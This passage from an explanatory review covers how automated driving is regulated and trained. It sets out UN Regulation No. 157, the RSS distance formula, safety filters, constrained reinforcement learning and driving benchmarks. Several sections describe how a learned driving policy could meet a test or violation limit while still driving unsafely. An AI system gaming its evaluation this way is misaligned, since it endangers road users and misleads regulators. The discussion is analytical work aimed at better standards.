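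The comparison is limited evidence for the fuzzy model because the model's designers ran the test. Zero collisions in 99 cases is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and highD contains no crashes. The designers acknowledge that the sample is small, and they did not tune the models to it.

The models also differed from the ones now in the regulation. The study's fuzzy driver treated braking at 3 m/s² as comfortable, whereas the regulation uses 4 m/s². In the 60 km/h example above, the study's version would start to slow at about 60 metres and the regulation's at 48. The regulation's version should brake needlessly less often, but it would not necessarily also avoid all 99 collisions. The study may also have understated how well the first model driver performs. Mattas and colleagues had it wait until the other car had moved a further 0.72 metres sideways, whereas the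 2023 text has it wait 0.4 seconds. These waits are equal only when the other car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the study's driver recognises the cut-in about a second later, and that delay may have caused some of the nine collisions.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, independently tested the regulation's two models on 38 near-crashes with cut-ins from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers, and the other, presumably the fuzzy one, reacted substantially earlier. Neither behaved like the competent and careful human it is supposed to represent. The late model is more worrying for defensive driving, because using it as the standard excuses automated systems for collisions that people avoid. A model that reacts too early may still be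 a good safety target, but the regulator then has to justify it on safety grounds, not as a description of how humans drive.

Anticipation did not help any model in the cut-out scenario. All of them avoided the stationary obstacle at speeds up to 60 km/h, but at motorway speeds each hit it in a few cases, because a driver cannot react to something hidden behind the vehicle ahead. Of the study's scenarios, this is the closest to the child behind the van. The driver can gain room only by choosing a longer gap or a lower speed beforehand, and the simulations fix both at the start.

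### Passing the standard while driving badly

Suppose a developer trains a policy on thousands of simulated cut-ins, with a large penalty for a collision and a small reward for every second saved. The policy could learn to hold its speed until the other car's tyre is well over the line and then brake at 6 m/s², missing the car by centimetres. That would satisfy the cut-in formula, but passengers would be thrown forward several times a week and the driver behind would get no early warning.

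The regulation has a clause against this, which requires the system to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, including vehicles that are cutting in, to keep its driving smooth and reduce risk before a situation becomes critical. But the clause sets no numerical threshold. The regulation also treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but does not limit how often a system may get into an emergency. An assessor who objects to the policy's behaviour would have to argue from the general wording.

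Road tests give the assessor some evidence. For a system that can drive in both heavy congestion and free-flowing traffic, they last at least 5 hours in the first and 10 in the second, or 16 hours in total if that comes first, provided the system has met every mandatory scenario. The authority measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and the position in the lane. It may judge other behaviour, such as braking without cause or cooperating with merging traffic, without measuring it. A 16-hour test would expose a policy that brakes violently at every cut-in, but would have about a 15% chance of catching one that does so once in 100 hours.

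The list of situations is also short. Besides the annex's three, the regulation sets a pass criterion for a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h while the vehicle travels at no more than 60 km/h. At higher speeds, the system need only have strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. The authority can add tests and chooses the speeds and gaps, including some in a "difficult" range. This makes it harder to train a policy just to pass the tests. The authority relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis for everything it doesn't test.

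Of the FIA's three qualities, the regulation covers safety directly and security by requiring compliance with a separate UN regulation on cybersecurity. It sets no limit on energy use. The FIA also wanted a ban on learning on the road. The regulation doesn't include one, but it requires manufacturers to document how any continuous learning algorithms process data. A system could therefore pass every test and later start keeping smaller margins because of what it learned from the traffic around it, unless the audit or the rules on software updates caught the change.

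### Why its defenders want a fixed standard

The regulation mostly works by defining the collisions that a system must avoid. Mattas and colleagues describe three alternatives. A regulator could require an overall safety result, such as a maximum number of deaths, and leave the proof to the developer. That is what policymakers care about, but deaths are too rare for a developer to prove it before sale. A regulator could instead average a system's results over a fixed set of scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. Or it could prescribe how the vehicle drives, which risks forcing every manufacturer into the same poor design.

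With a model driver, an engineer can calculate before building anything whether a given cut-in has to end without a crash, and an authority can repeat the calculation. In 2020 slides for SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving, the Centre presented the "attentive human driver" as a simplified approach that considers a limited number of inputs. With fewer inputs, engineers and authorities have less to argue about. The Centre has also published the code for its fuzzy model, so two authorities that enter the same cut-in should get the same answer, which matters when one country has to accept another's approval.

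A fixed model can also rank the tests by difficulty. The fuzzy scores sort preventable cut-ins into easy, medium and difficult, and an authority can use them to ensure that a manufacturer doesn't pass on easy ones alone. The requirement covers only the result, so a manufacturer can use a learned policy, hand-written rules or both, and can compete to build a system that drives more smoothly than the model.

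These are good reasons to have a repeatable test, which is much easier to enforce than a vague duty to drive defensively, but they don't show that the chosen numbers are right. Mattas and colleagues concede that such requirements give little indication of how many crashes a system would prevent compared with a human driver, and that badly chosen ones could do harm. They also limit the approach to situations that are fairly simple to describe. A motorway lane qualifies because a handful of manoeuvres can represent most of the serious danger from other vehicles. No one has a formula that covers all the parked vans, children, cyclists and dogs on a residential street, which is one reason the broader UN rules of 2026 also require a safety case from the manufacturer.

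## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a minimum distance that can override a planner

UN Regulation No. 157 uses its simulated drivers to judge a system before approval. A distance rule can also run inside the car, checking each action proposed by the planner (the software that chooses path and speed) and overriding unsafe ones. The best-known such rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye model in the Joint Research Centre's comparison. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, but the researchers wanted a definition that an engineer could calculate.

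They also wanted to avoid relying on miles driven as proof of safety. They assumed that society would accept automated driving only if it caused at most one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

### Five rules and a formula

RSS turns five familiar rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
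2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way. A green light doesn't entitle a car to hit another that is stuck in the junction.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule gives the minimum following distance. Suppose the front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at b_max until it stops. The rear car, travelling at v_r, needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking it commits to. The distance it needs is:

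d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. When the front car is much faster, the result is negative and the "max" replaces it with zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max, so once the cars are travelling at the same speed, the gap only shrinks until both have stopped.

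Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car covers 21 metres before braking, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Other parameters give very different results at the same speed:

| ρ (s) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) | Time gap (s) |
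|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 61.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4 | no limit | 81.5 | 4.1 |

The first row is close to the National Safety Council's three seconds. The second is shorter than the two seconds that British drivers learn, and an instructor would probably call the third tailgating. The same proof covers all three, so whoever sets the parameters decides how defensive the car is. A developer who commits to harder braking gets a shorter gap, but the passengers and the driver behind must cope with the harder stop. The car must also be able to brake that hard on the actual road. A distance based on 6 m/s² does not protect a car that can manage only 3 m/s² on ice.

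Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the parameters, with different values for humans and software, and for wet or icy roads. They reject the last row because it treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only when both the forward and sideways distances are too short, so cars may drive side by side as long as neither drifts towards the other.

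### What the no-blame guarantee proves

When the gap to the car in front becomes too short, the car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b_min or harder until it has stopped or the gap is long enough again. The proof works by induction. When the gap shrinks to d, the formula ensures that the car still has room to stop, so it can't hit the car in front before the gap is safe again. The same argument applies each time the gap gets too short. The car calculates a separate limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest, which keeps the check quick in heavy traffic.

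*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the single-lane case with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The method also extends the proof to code that engineers can run in a simulator.

The guarantee is that a car following the rules will not cause a collision. It can still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the others from hitting it. If every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions at all. The proof needs several assumptions:

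- The car knows where the other road users are and how fast they are moving.
- It responds within ρ seconds and its brakes deliver at least b_min.
- The car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.
- Road users hidden from view stay within the speeds that the rule assumes for them.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes the general point that the proof constrains everyone in the scene, including people the developer doesn't control. Suppose the front car in the first row of the table brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A rear car that accelerated during its response time and then braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 6 m/s. If the rear car had held its speed before braking, it would stop with 6.5 metres to spare. The formula therefore has some slack, but the proof doesn't cover a front car that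 brakes harder than assumed.

### The child behind the van

The fourth rule covers the parked van. Assuming the worst about every hidden spot would make driving impossible, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that hidden people and vehicles keep within set speeds. In one of their examples, the driving software may assume that a child behind a parked car will not dart out recklessly. They expect that a car passing a parked bus will not need to slow down very much.

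Suppose the child comes into view 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path and crosses at a constant speed. The car begins braking after half a second, at 7 m/s². It must either get its front past her before she reaches its path or stop short of her. One or the other is possible wherever she appears only if

v ≤ 2 × 7 × (T − 0.5)

where v is the car's speed in m/s and T the time she takes to cover the 1.5 metres. If the rule assumes she walks at 1 m/s, T is 1.5 seconds and the car may do 14 m/s, about 31 mph. If it assumes she runs at 2 m/s, the limit is 3.5 m/s, about 8 mph. (She could still run into the side of the car.) RSS thus supplies the kind of limit that was missing from the FIA's proposal, but the number still depends on a judgement about children.

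### Putting the rule around a learned policy

A safety filter is a separate check that replaces a planner's action when the action would break a safety rule. With RSS it works like this:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as accelerating at 1 m/s².
2. The filter calculates the minimum distance to each road user nearby and the strongest acceleration that the rules allow.
3. If the proposal is within the limits, the car carries it out. Otherwise the filter substitutes a permitted action, often braking.

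The open-source simulator CARLA includes a library of this kind, which turns sensor data into restrictions on the vehicle's controls, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). An inspector can read the filter like any other hand-written rule, whereas a limit built into the policy's training can't be inspected separately. A developer can also retrain the policy without changing the filter.

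Engineers also build filters from control barrier functions. They define a margin h that reaches zero at the edge of danger and, in the simplest version, require it to shrink no faster than k·h, where k is a constant they choose. If h is the spare distance to an obstacle and k is 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 10 m/s with 20 metres to spare, but only 5 m/s with 10 metres. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the planner's. It slows the car gradually, whereas RSS does not intervene until the gap is too short. The constant again determines how defensive the car is. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) shows that different settings make a simulated car turn away from the same obstacle earlier or later.

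### What filters achieved in simulation

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) adds a barrier-function filter to a diffusion planner, which learns from human driving and produces a path by refining random noise in steps. Ku and Lyu tested it in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic in four cities. They used all 68 scenarios from a standard set where the planner crashed without the filter. The filter could change the car's speed but not its steering, because correcting the steering might send the car into another lane. The filter cut the crash rate from 100% to 10%. With five other safety methods on the same planner, the rate was between 74% and 89%.

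Since every scenario in that group began as a failure, the filter could only improve the result. The full set is a better check for side effects, and on it nuPlan's score for safety, progress and comfort rose from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1. The main drawback was computing time. Applying the filter at every refinement step made planning five times slower, at about two plans a second, so a car at 20 m/s would travel 10 metres between plans. Applying it once at the end took only 1.5 times as long as using no filter, but 17% of the 68 scenarios still ended in a crash. Ku and Lyu attribute the crashes that remained when the filter ran at every step to simulated drivers who sometimes surround the car and leave it no way out.

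*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports a test of its filter on a learned controller that steers several cars through an intersection as quickly as it can. In 100 test cases, the controller without the filter caused collisions in 4 with three cars, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented every collision but also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

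*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested filters that corrected car-following policies after the policies had stopped learning. Depending on the version, the filter made between 1,132 and 1,286 unsafe episodes safe, and it made no safe episode unsafe. But the conditions were favourable, because the filter read exact positions and speeds from the simulator and the car in front braked at only 4 m/s².

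Some filters leave most collisions in place. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), adding a correcting layer to a learned planner reduced collisions over 220 routes from 117 to 97. The cars also drove further, so the collision rate fell by about a third, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. Even the lower rate is too high for any regulator to approve, so the filter doesn't make up for such a poor planner.

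In the same experiments, some ways of reducing collisions limited the car's progress much more than others. When the developers removed the term that rewards progress, collisions fell but the car made far less headway. When they removed a check for overlap between the car's outline and obstacles, collisions rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2%.

The layer in *CoSafe* (2026), which combines what several vehicles perceive, took about 80 milliseconds per intervention, less than half the time the fastest driving system in the comparison needed. It prevented many collisions by leaving cars stalled or blocking one another. A regulator that counts only crashes would miss this problem, because a stationary car can satisfy a collision rule indefinitely.

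After each update, a regulator could also measure the share of a policy's actions that a filter changes. A policy that needs constant correction may never break the limit, but it doesn't tend towards defensive driving. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), this share fell from 13.7% to 6.1% after further training with the filter switched on. Throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles a second, so the drop wasn't caused by vehicles stopping.

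### IEEE 2846 leaves the numbers open

Every filter depends on assumptions about how other people will behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, defines the minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a developer must consider in a number of driving scenarios. It applies to safety models in general and doesn't prescribe RSS. IEEE has also published a white paper on how several formal models use the assumptions.

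The standard sets no values. A developer may have to consider how hard the car in front could brake, but the standard doesn't specify whether to assume 6 m/s² or 10. In the earlier example, with the rear car braking at 4 m/s², the first figure gives a minimum distance of 48 metres and the second 61.5. A developer using either figure could claim to follow the standard. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to find and validate values for a given situation. These methods make the values easier to audit, but the developer still chooses them.

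IEEE 2846 doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the scope statement on its working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. An authority could therefore use the standard as a checklist for a safety case, but would need to set its own numerical pass mark.

### Too cautious for dense traffic?

At 20 m/s, a lane of 4.5-metre cars carries about 1,180 vehicles an hour with 56.5-metre gaps and about 1,760 with 36.3-metre gaps. Other drivers will also move into the longer gap, forcing the car to fall back again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, acknowledges that its rules can sacrifice comfort, progress and fuel efficiency. Fuel efficiency matters for the FIA's environmental demand.

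Defenders of RSS can answer that the distance is adjustable and that the rule need not rely on braking alone. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that the distances are conservative by design, and that a car may be able to steer around an obstacle it can't stop for. If the rule counts swerving as a proper response, a shorter gap is enough. Swerving works better on an open road than in dense traffic, where the next lane is often full.

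Developers can also take the assumptions from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025) infers limits on acceleration and braking from how nearby vehicles have been moving, with separate settings for motorways and cities. The safety model that Leung and colleagues learned from motorway driving was less conservative than common alternatives. But ordinary recordings contain few emergency stops, so a limit fitted to them may be too low for the rare driver who brakes as hard as possible. The Joint Research Centre's comparison, in which RSS rarely braked unnecessarily, suggests that the rule is workable on a motorway. It is harder to say how much road capacity a regulator will give up for a longer gap.

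### What the filter can't see

If the sensors miss the child, the filter treats the road as empty and lets the car continue. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the sensors are correct is false. A forged sensor signal would have the same effect, so the filter doesn't protect against that kind of attack either.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If each subsystem fails dangerously in one hour out of 30,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could check each subsystem on a manageable amount of recorded driving. This estimate holds only if the failures are independent, and low sun or heavy rain could affect both subsystems at once.

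A test in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) supports the case for separation. In the CARLA simulator, the learned driving agent crashed in every run when a fault hid an obstacle from it. With a safety layer that could still detect the obstacle, the car braked in time. These runs ended once the car stopped, so they don't show whether it could have completed its route.

A filter can also allow for known delays. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes one that received another car's position late, with the delay varied in half-second steps. The filter intervened earlier when the delay was longer, because it assumed the worst case for what the other car had done since. Allowing for delay does not help when the sensors fail to detect a child at all.

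Authorities therefore need evidence about the planner and the filter together. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled a car whose planner and safety monitor can fail together in hazardous situations. The chance of an accident within 9,100 hours was above 3% with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and well below 1% with a tenth of that rate.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

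Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not respond as required. The FIA asked instead that the car avoid harming people. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car approach at normal speed and don't hold it responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A defensive driver who saw the pedestrian looking at a phone would slow down.

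"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" has the same weakness in its treatment of a stationary car hidden by the vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², it gives a braking distance of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds. It rejects that gap as unrealistic on a motorway, so the follower may assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment, the follower may crash without anyone being clearly responsible. Yet even with a full second to respond, the follower would need only 75 metres, or 2.5 seconds, less than the three seconds the National Safety Council recommends to ordinary drivers.

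RSS can also assign blame to the wrong road user. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS may hold a car responsible for departing from the required response even when doing so helps others.

The fifth rule is a partial reply, since it requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, and only if the car can avoid the crash without endangering others. When it can't, the rule provides no way to identify the least harmful crash.

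A regulator could do more by changing the assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already give pedestrians priority on residential streets, and a rule could also require cars to allow for a stationary obstacle hidden ahead. The authority could also count injuries regardless of fault. If pedestrians kept stepping out in front of one developer's cars, the developer would have to deal with the problem even if its cars had never broken a rule.

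## Experiments that train a driving policy under a safety limit

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions while the car is driving. Developers can also build the safety limit into training, so that the policy learns to stay within it. Researchers usually do this in a simulator by limiting the average number of unsafe events. Whether the trained car "always tends toward" safe driving then depends on what counts as an unsafe event and where the permitted ones happen.

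### Reward, cost and the limit d

The mathematical framework is called a constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t, the car is in a situation s_t and takes an action a_t, and the simulator returns two scores. The reward r covers things like progress and comfort. The cost c covers unsafe events, for example 1 whenever the gap ahead is too short and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the policy π that solves this problem:

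maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

E is the average over many trips, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Because the two scores stay separate, the developer or a regulator chooses d instead of deciding how many seconds of delay equal one collision.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve the problem, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. It merges the two scores into one expression with an adjustable weight λ:

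min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_r(π) + λ(J_c(π) − d)

In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. The policy drives a batch of simulated trips, and the software estimates J_c.
2. If the estimate is above d, λ rises. If it is below d, λ falls, but never below zero.
3. The software adjusts the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c.

With a fixed penalty there is no second step, and λ stays where the developer set it.

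In the earlier example of the parked van, a car that never slowed would hit a child on one pass in 10,000, and only a fixed penalty above 40,000 points made it slow. That threshold would double if the penalty for delay doubled. If the developer instead sets a limit of one collision in 100,000 passes, a policy that never slows exceeds it tenfold. λ then rises until it passes 40,000 and the car begins to slow, so the developer doesn't need to calculate the threshold.

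But the car doesn't end up slowing on every pass, because doing so puts it below the limit, λ drops back under 40,000, and driving straight past scores higher again. The best policy under this limit slows on 90% of passes, picked at random, and drives straight past on the other 10%, which uses up the whole allowance. A fixed penalty of 50,000 would have made the car slow on every pass. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that in some constrained problems, every optimal policy acts partly at random.

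Collisions are also a poor choice of cost because they are rare. A batch of 1,000 passes at full speed has about a 90% chance of containing no collisions, in which case λ would fall when it should rise. Counting every pass on which the car is going too fast to stop avoids this problem, because each fast pass then adds to the cost.

Adjusting λ can also make training unstable. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares its method with two Lagrangian ones, in which λ grew so quickly after violations that training oscillated. The resulting controllers behaved unstably in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which combine a physical vehicle with simulated surroundings. The comparison used a single random seed, so luck may explain part of the difference between the methods.

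### Ten violations in one place

A limit of 0.01 violations per trip allows 10 violations in 1,000 trips. If the car passes a parked van at dusk on exactly 10 of those trips, it could drive too fast past the van every time, drive correctly everywhere else, and still meet the limit. Its failure rate beside vans at dusk would be 100%. Training may push the policy towards this pattern, because the policy gains most from violations in situations where driving cautiously would add the most time.

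Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every 80 milliseconds, a violation 20 seconds ahead counts about 8% as much as an immediate one.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version of the method that replaces the single λ with a separate weight λ(s) for each situation. The weight for parked vans at dusk would then keep rising until the car slowed down for them, however well it drove elsewhere. But training has to learn these weights too, and rare situations supply few examples. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by setting separate limits for the situations it cares about, such as a maximum number of violations per 1,000 parked vans.

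Even a limit of zero doesn't guarantee zero violations. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, trained simulated robots on seven tasks with a Lagrangian method and a limit of zero. They reported the best of several runs for each task, with violations on less than 1% of steps in six tasks and 3.91% in the seventh.

### A one-second headway on German motorways

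In *Adaptive Autopilot*, Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024) tried to make a car follow others as a human would while keeping a headway of at least one second. They used highD, the motorway recordings used in the Joint Research Centre's comparison of driver models.

Their software first sorted about 2.6 million rows of data into aggressive, normal and conservative driving. For each style, a neural network learned to predict how hard a human would accelerate or brake. They then trained a policy in a simple simulator, where the car ahead repeated its recorded movements. The policy was rewarded for matching the predicted human and for driving smoothly, and penalized whenever the headway was too short.

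The limit mattered only for the aggressive style. Conservative and normal drivers rarely come within a second of the car ahead, so λ ended near zero and the policies copied them closely, with typical acceleration errors of 0.013 and 0.043 m/s². Aggressive drivers do come that close, so λ stayed above zero for their policy. Its error was 0.282 m/s² because it copied them less closely to keep its distance. These results suggest that the method can correct a bad habit in the training data while preserving good driving.

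The evidence that the car respected the limit is weaker. Selvaraj and colleagues state that the aggressive policy kept a headway of around one second without violating the threshold, but also that it starts braking when the headway drops below the threshold. They show one trace for each style and give no violation rate. Their printed cost formula also flags headways above the limit instead of below it, which would teach a car to tailgate, though this is presumably a misprint.

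The one-second limit is also low, at a third of what the National Safety Council recommends. The policy could brake at no more than 4 m/s² and took 1.3 seconds to reach that rate. At 30 m/s and one second behind, a car with this braking would hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked harder than about 4.4 m/s², even if the car reacted instantly. The first model driver in UN Regulation No. 157 brakes at 7.6 m/s². A policy could therefore satisfy this constraint on every trip without driving defensively.

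### Learning the limit from people

Choosing the right limit for every street by hand is difficult. In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) note that a fixed clearance from parked vehicles works in most places but can leave the car with no permitted path on a narrow road. They tried to learn the limits from recordings of human drivers on US Highway 101 in the public NGSIM dataset.

One neural network learned from recordings what ordinary driving looks like. A planner then picked the best of 91 candidate paths, made by combining seven positions across the road with 13 speeds. When the chosen path looked unlike anything in the recordings, the software labelled that behaviour forbidden, and a second network learned to recognise it. The planner then tried again under the new restrictions, and the cycle repeated.

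With the finished limits, 0.5% of plans led to a collision, 0.3% left the road, and in 1.6% of cases the planner found no permitted path. A car that made one such plan every five seconds would crash between three and four times an hour, but this overstates the danger because a real car would replan much more often, and the other vehicles in the test followed their recorded paths and couldn't get out of the way. But the test also evaluated each plan separately, so it did not measure how small errors build up over a longer drive.

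Limits learned this way depend on the habits of the recorded drivers, as imitation does. If few of those drivers pass a van at 8 mph, the software may forbid doing so even when it is the safest option.

Lindner and colleagues summarised each demonstrated way of driving by how often it led to four events: speeding, getting too close, colliding and leaving the road. If one safe driver gets too close in 10% of steps and never speeds, and another speeds in 10% and never gets too close, then a policy that does each in 5% of steps is also safe. Each limit applies to a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the average of two drivers within a limit is also within it. A policy that does each in 10% of steps might break a limit that neither driver broke, so the method excludes it. The new policy can aim for any destination, as long as its frequencies are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones.

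Lindner and colleagues tested the method at a simulated four-way junction, using demonstrations from software rather than people. In one experiment, the limits came from traffic whose drivers kept large distances, and the new policy had to work among aggressive drivers who kept small ones. The policy stayed within the limits, while plain imitation of the demonstrations became unsafe. Other methods turned the demonstrations into a penalty in the reward. Their policies usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and got too close to other cars, and did so much more often when the destination changed. The researchers think the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward, which is also the weakness of the fixed penalty at the van.

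This result supports limits over penalties, but it doesn't show that a car can drive safely after a sudden change in traffic. The experiment kept the same limits but trained a new policy among the aggressive drivers. When training found no acceptable policy, the method fell back on keeping the car stopped before the junction. The definition of "safe" was also loose, allowing collisions in up to 5% of time steps and speeding in up to 20%. No authority would approve those limits, and the experiment did not test whether the method works with limits a thousand times stricter.

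People can also judge the driving instead of demonstrating it. Chirra and colleagues simulated such an evaluator with a script that used the true cost to mark stretches of driving as safe or unsafe, and the software learned the cost from those marks. In three simulated road scenes (a lane change, a blocked path and an overtaking manoeuvre), the policy was about as safe as one trained on the true cost. Driving instructors could in principle supply the marks, which would bring their idea of defensive driving directly into training, but the study did not test how consistent human judgements would be.

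Later work has made learned limits less absolute. *DRIVE* (2025) learns the probability that an action is acceptable, using drone recordings of German junctions. It compared four methods on two sets of recordings, and average success ranged from 69% to 90%. An authority using such a limit would still have to decide which probability counts as a breach.

In the recent experiment most relevant to defensive driving, the policy did not learn to anticipate danger. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added a signal from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description, to constrained training in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Catastrophic failures fell by 12.2 percentage points in the harder setting but rose in the easier one. The test scenes came from the same pool as the training scenes. On a separate racing task, the CLIP score never rose before a collision,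 so it gave the policy no early warning, and the cost mostly reflected how far the car had driven.

### Scoring complete drives

Most recent end-to-end systems learn by imitation. An easy way to test one is to replay a recording and measure how closely the system's plan matches the human driver's. In this open-loop test, the system's mistakes don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system controls a simulated car, so braking late leaves it a shorter gap to the vehicle ahead. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of test scenes in motorway roadworks, notes that only closed-loop testing can reveal a trade-off between progress and safety, because in a replay the recording fixes the car's progress.

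*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. It consists of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of scenario. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains the driving score: the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The score for a single route therefore works out like this:

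| What the car does | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes the route without an infraction | 100 |
| Hits a pedestrian and completes the route | 50 |
| Stops for good halfway, without an infraction | 50 |
| Hits a car, runs a red light and completes the route | 42 |

A car that hits a child and drives on therefore scores the same as one that stops safely and stays put. This is another fixed penalty, and it weighs injury against progress in a way that few people would accept. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark modelled partly on Bench2Drive, sets the factor for hitting a pedestrian to zero.

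Benchmarks also differ in how they treat slow driving. An older scoring method multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly, the same penalty as for running a red light. Bench2Drive reports speed separately and allows more time. The Hydra-NeXt system scored 65.89 under the older rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. Even the separate efficiency figure penalizes defensive driving, because it compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). A car that slows for a parked van when other cars don't will lose efficiency, and slowing down won't improve its score unless a child steps out from behind the van.

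In March 2026, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* reported a driving score of 86.97, which it described as the best result so far. The system completed 71.97% of routes without an infraction. On the other 28%, it broke a rule, hit something or failed to finish in time. The routes are only about 150 metres long, each contains one dangerous situation, and the system had seen the test towns during training. It learned by imitating a program that scores 97.02, so the choice of teacher accounts for part of the result.

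A single score can also hide a change for the worse. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) describes a system that often got stuck because one part of the network held the brake while another produced a plan to move. After a rule was added to deal with this, blocked routes fell from 41 to 24, but collisions with vehicles rose from 0.44 to 0.62 per route. The driving score changed by only 1.59 points, less than its margin of error, so a regulator who saw only that score would have missed both changes. The simulator's set-up also differed between the runs, so the rule may not fully explain the results.

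The choice of score can change which system ranks first. *WZPlanner* (2026) compared four systems on simulated roadworks in clear, foggy and stormy weather, and the system with the highest driving score did not complete the most routes successfully.

Some newer tests, such as those in *Lao Siji* (2026), run driving software in simulators that reconstruct recordings of real streets and redraw the scene from wherever the car goes. One of these simulators, AlpaSim, counts at-fault collisions, but its other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so they don't react if the car cuts them off. Counting only at-fault collisions also has the same limitation as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

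### A traffic rule as a formula

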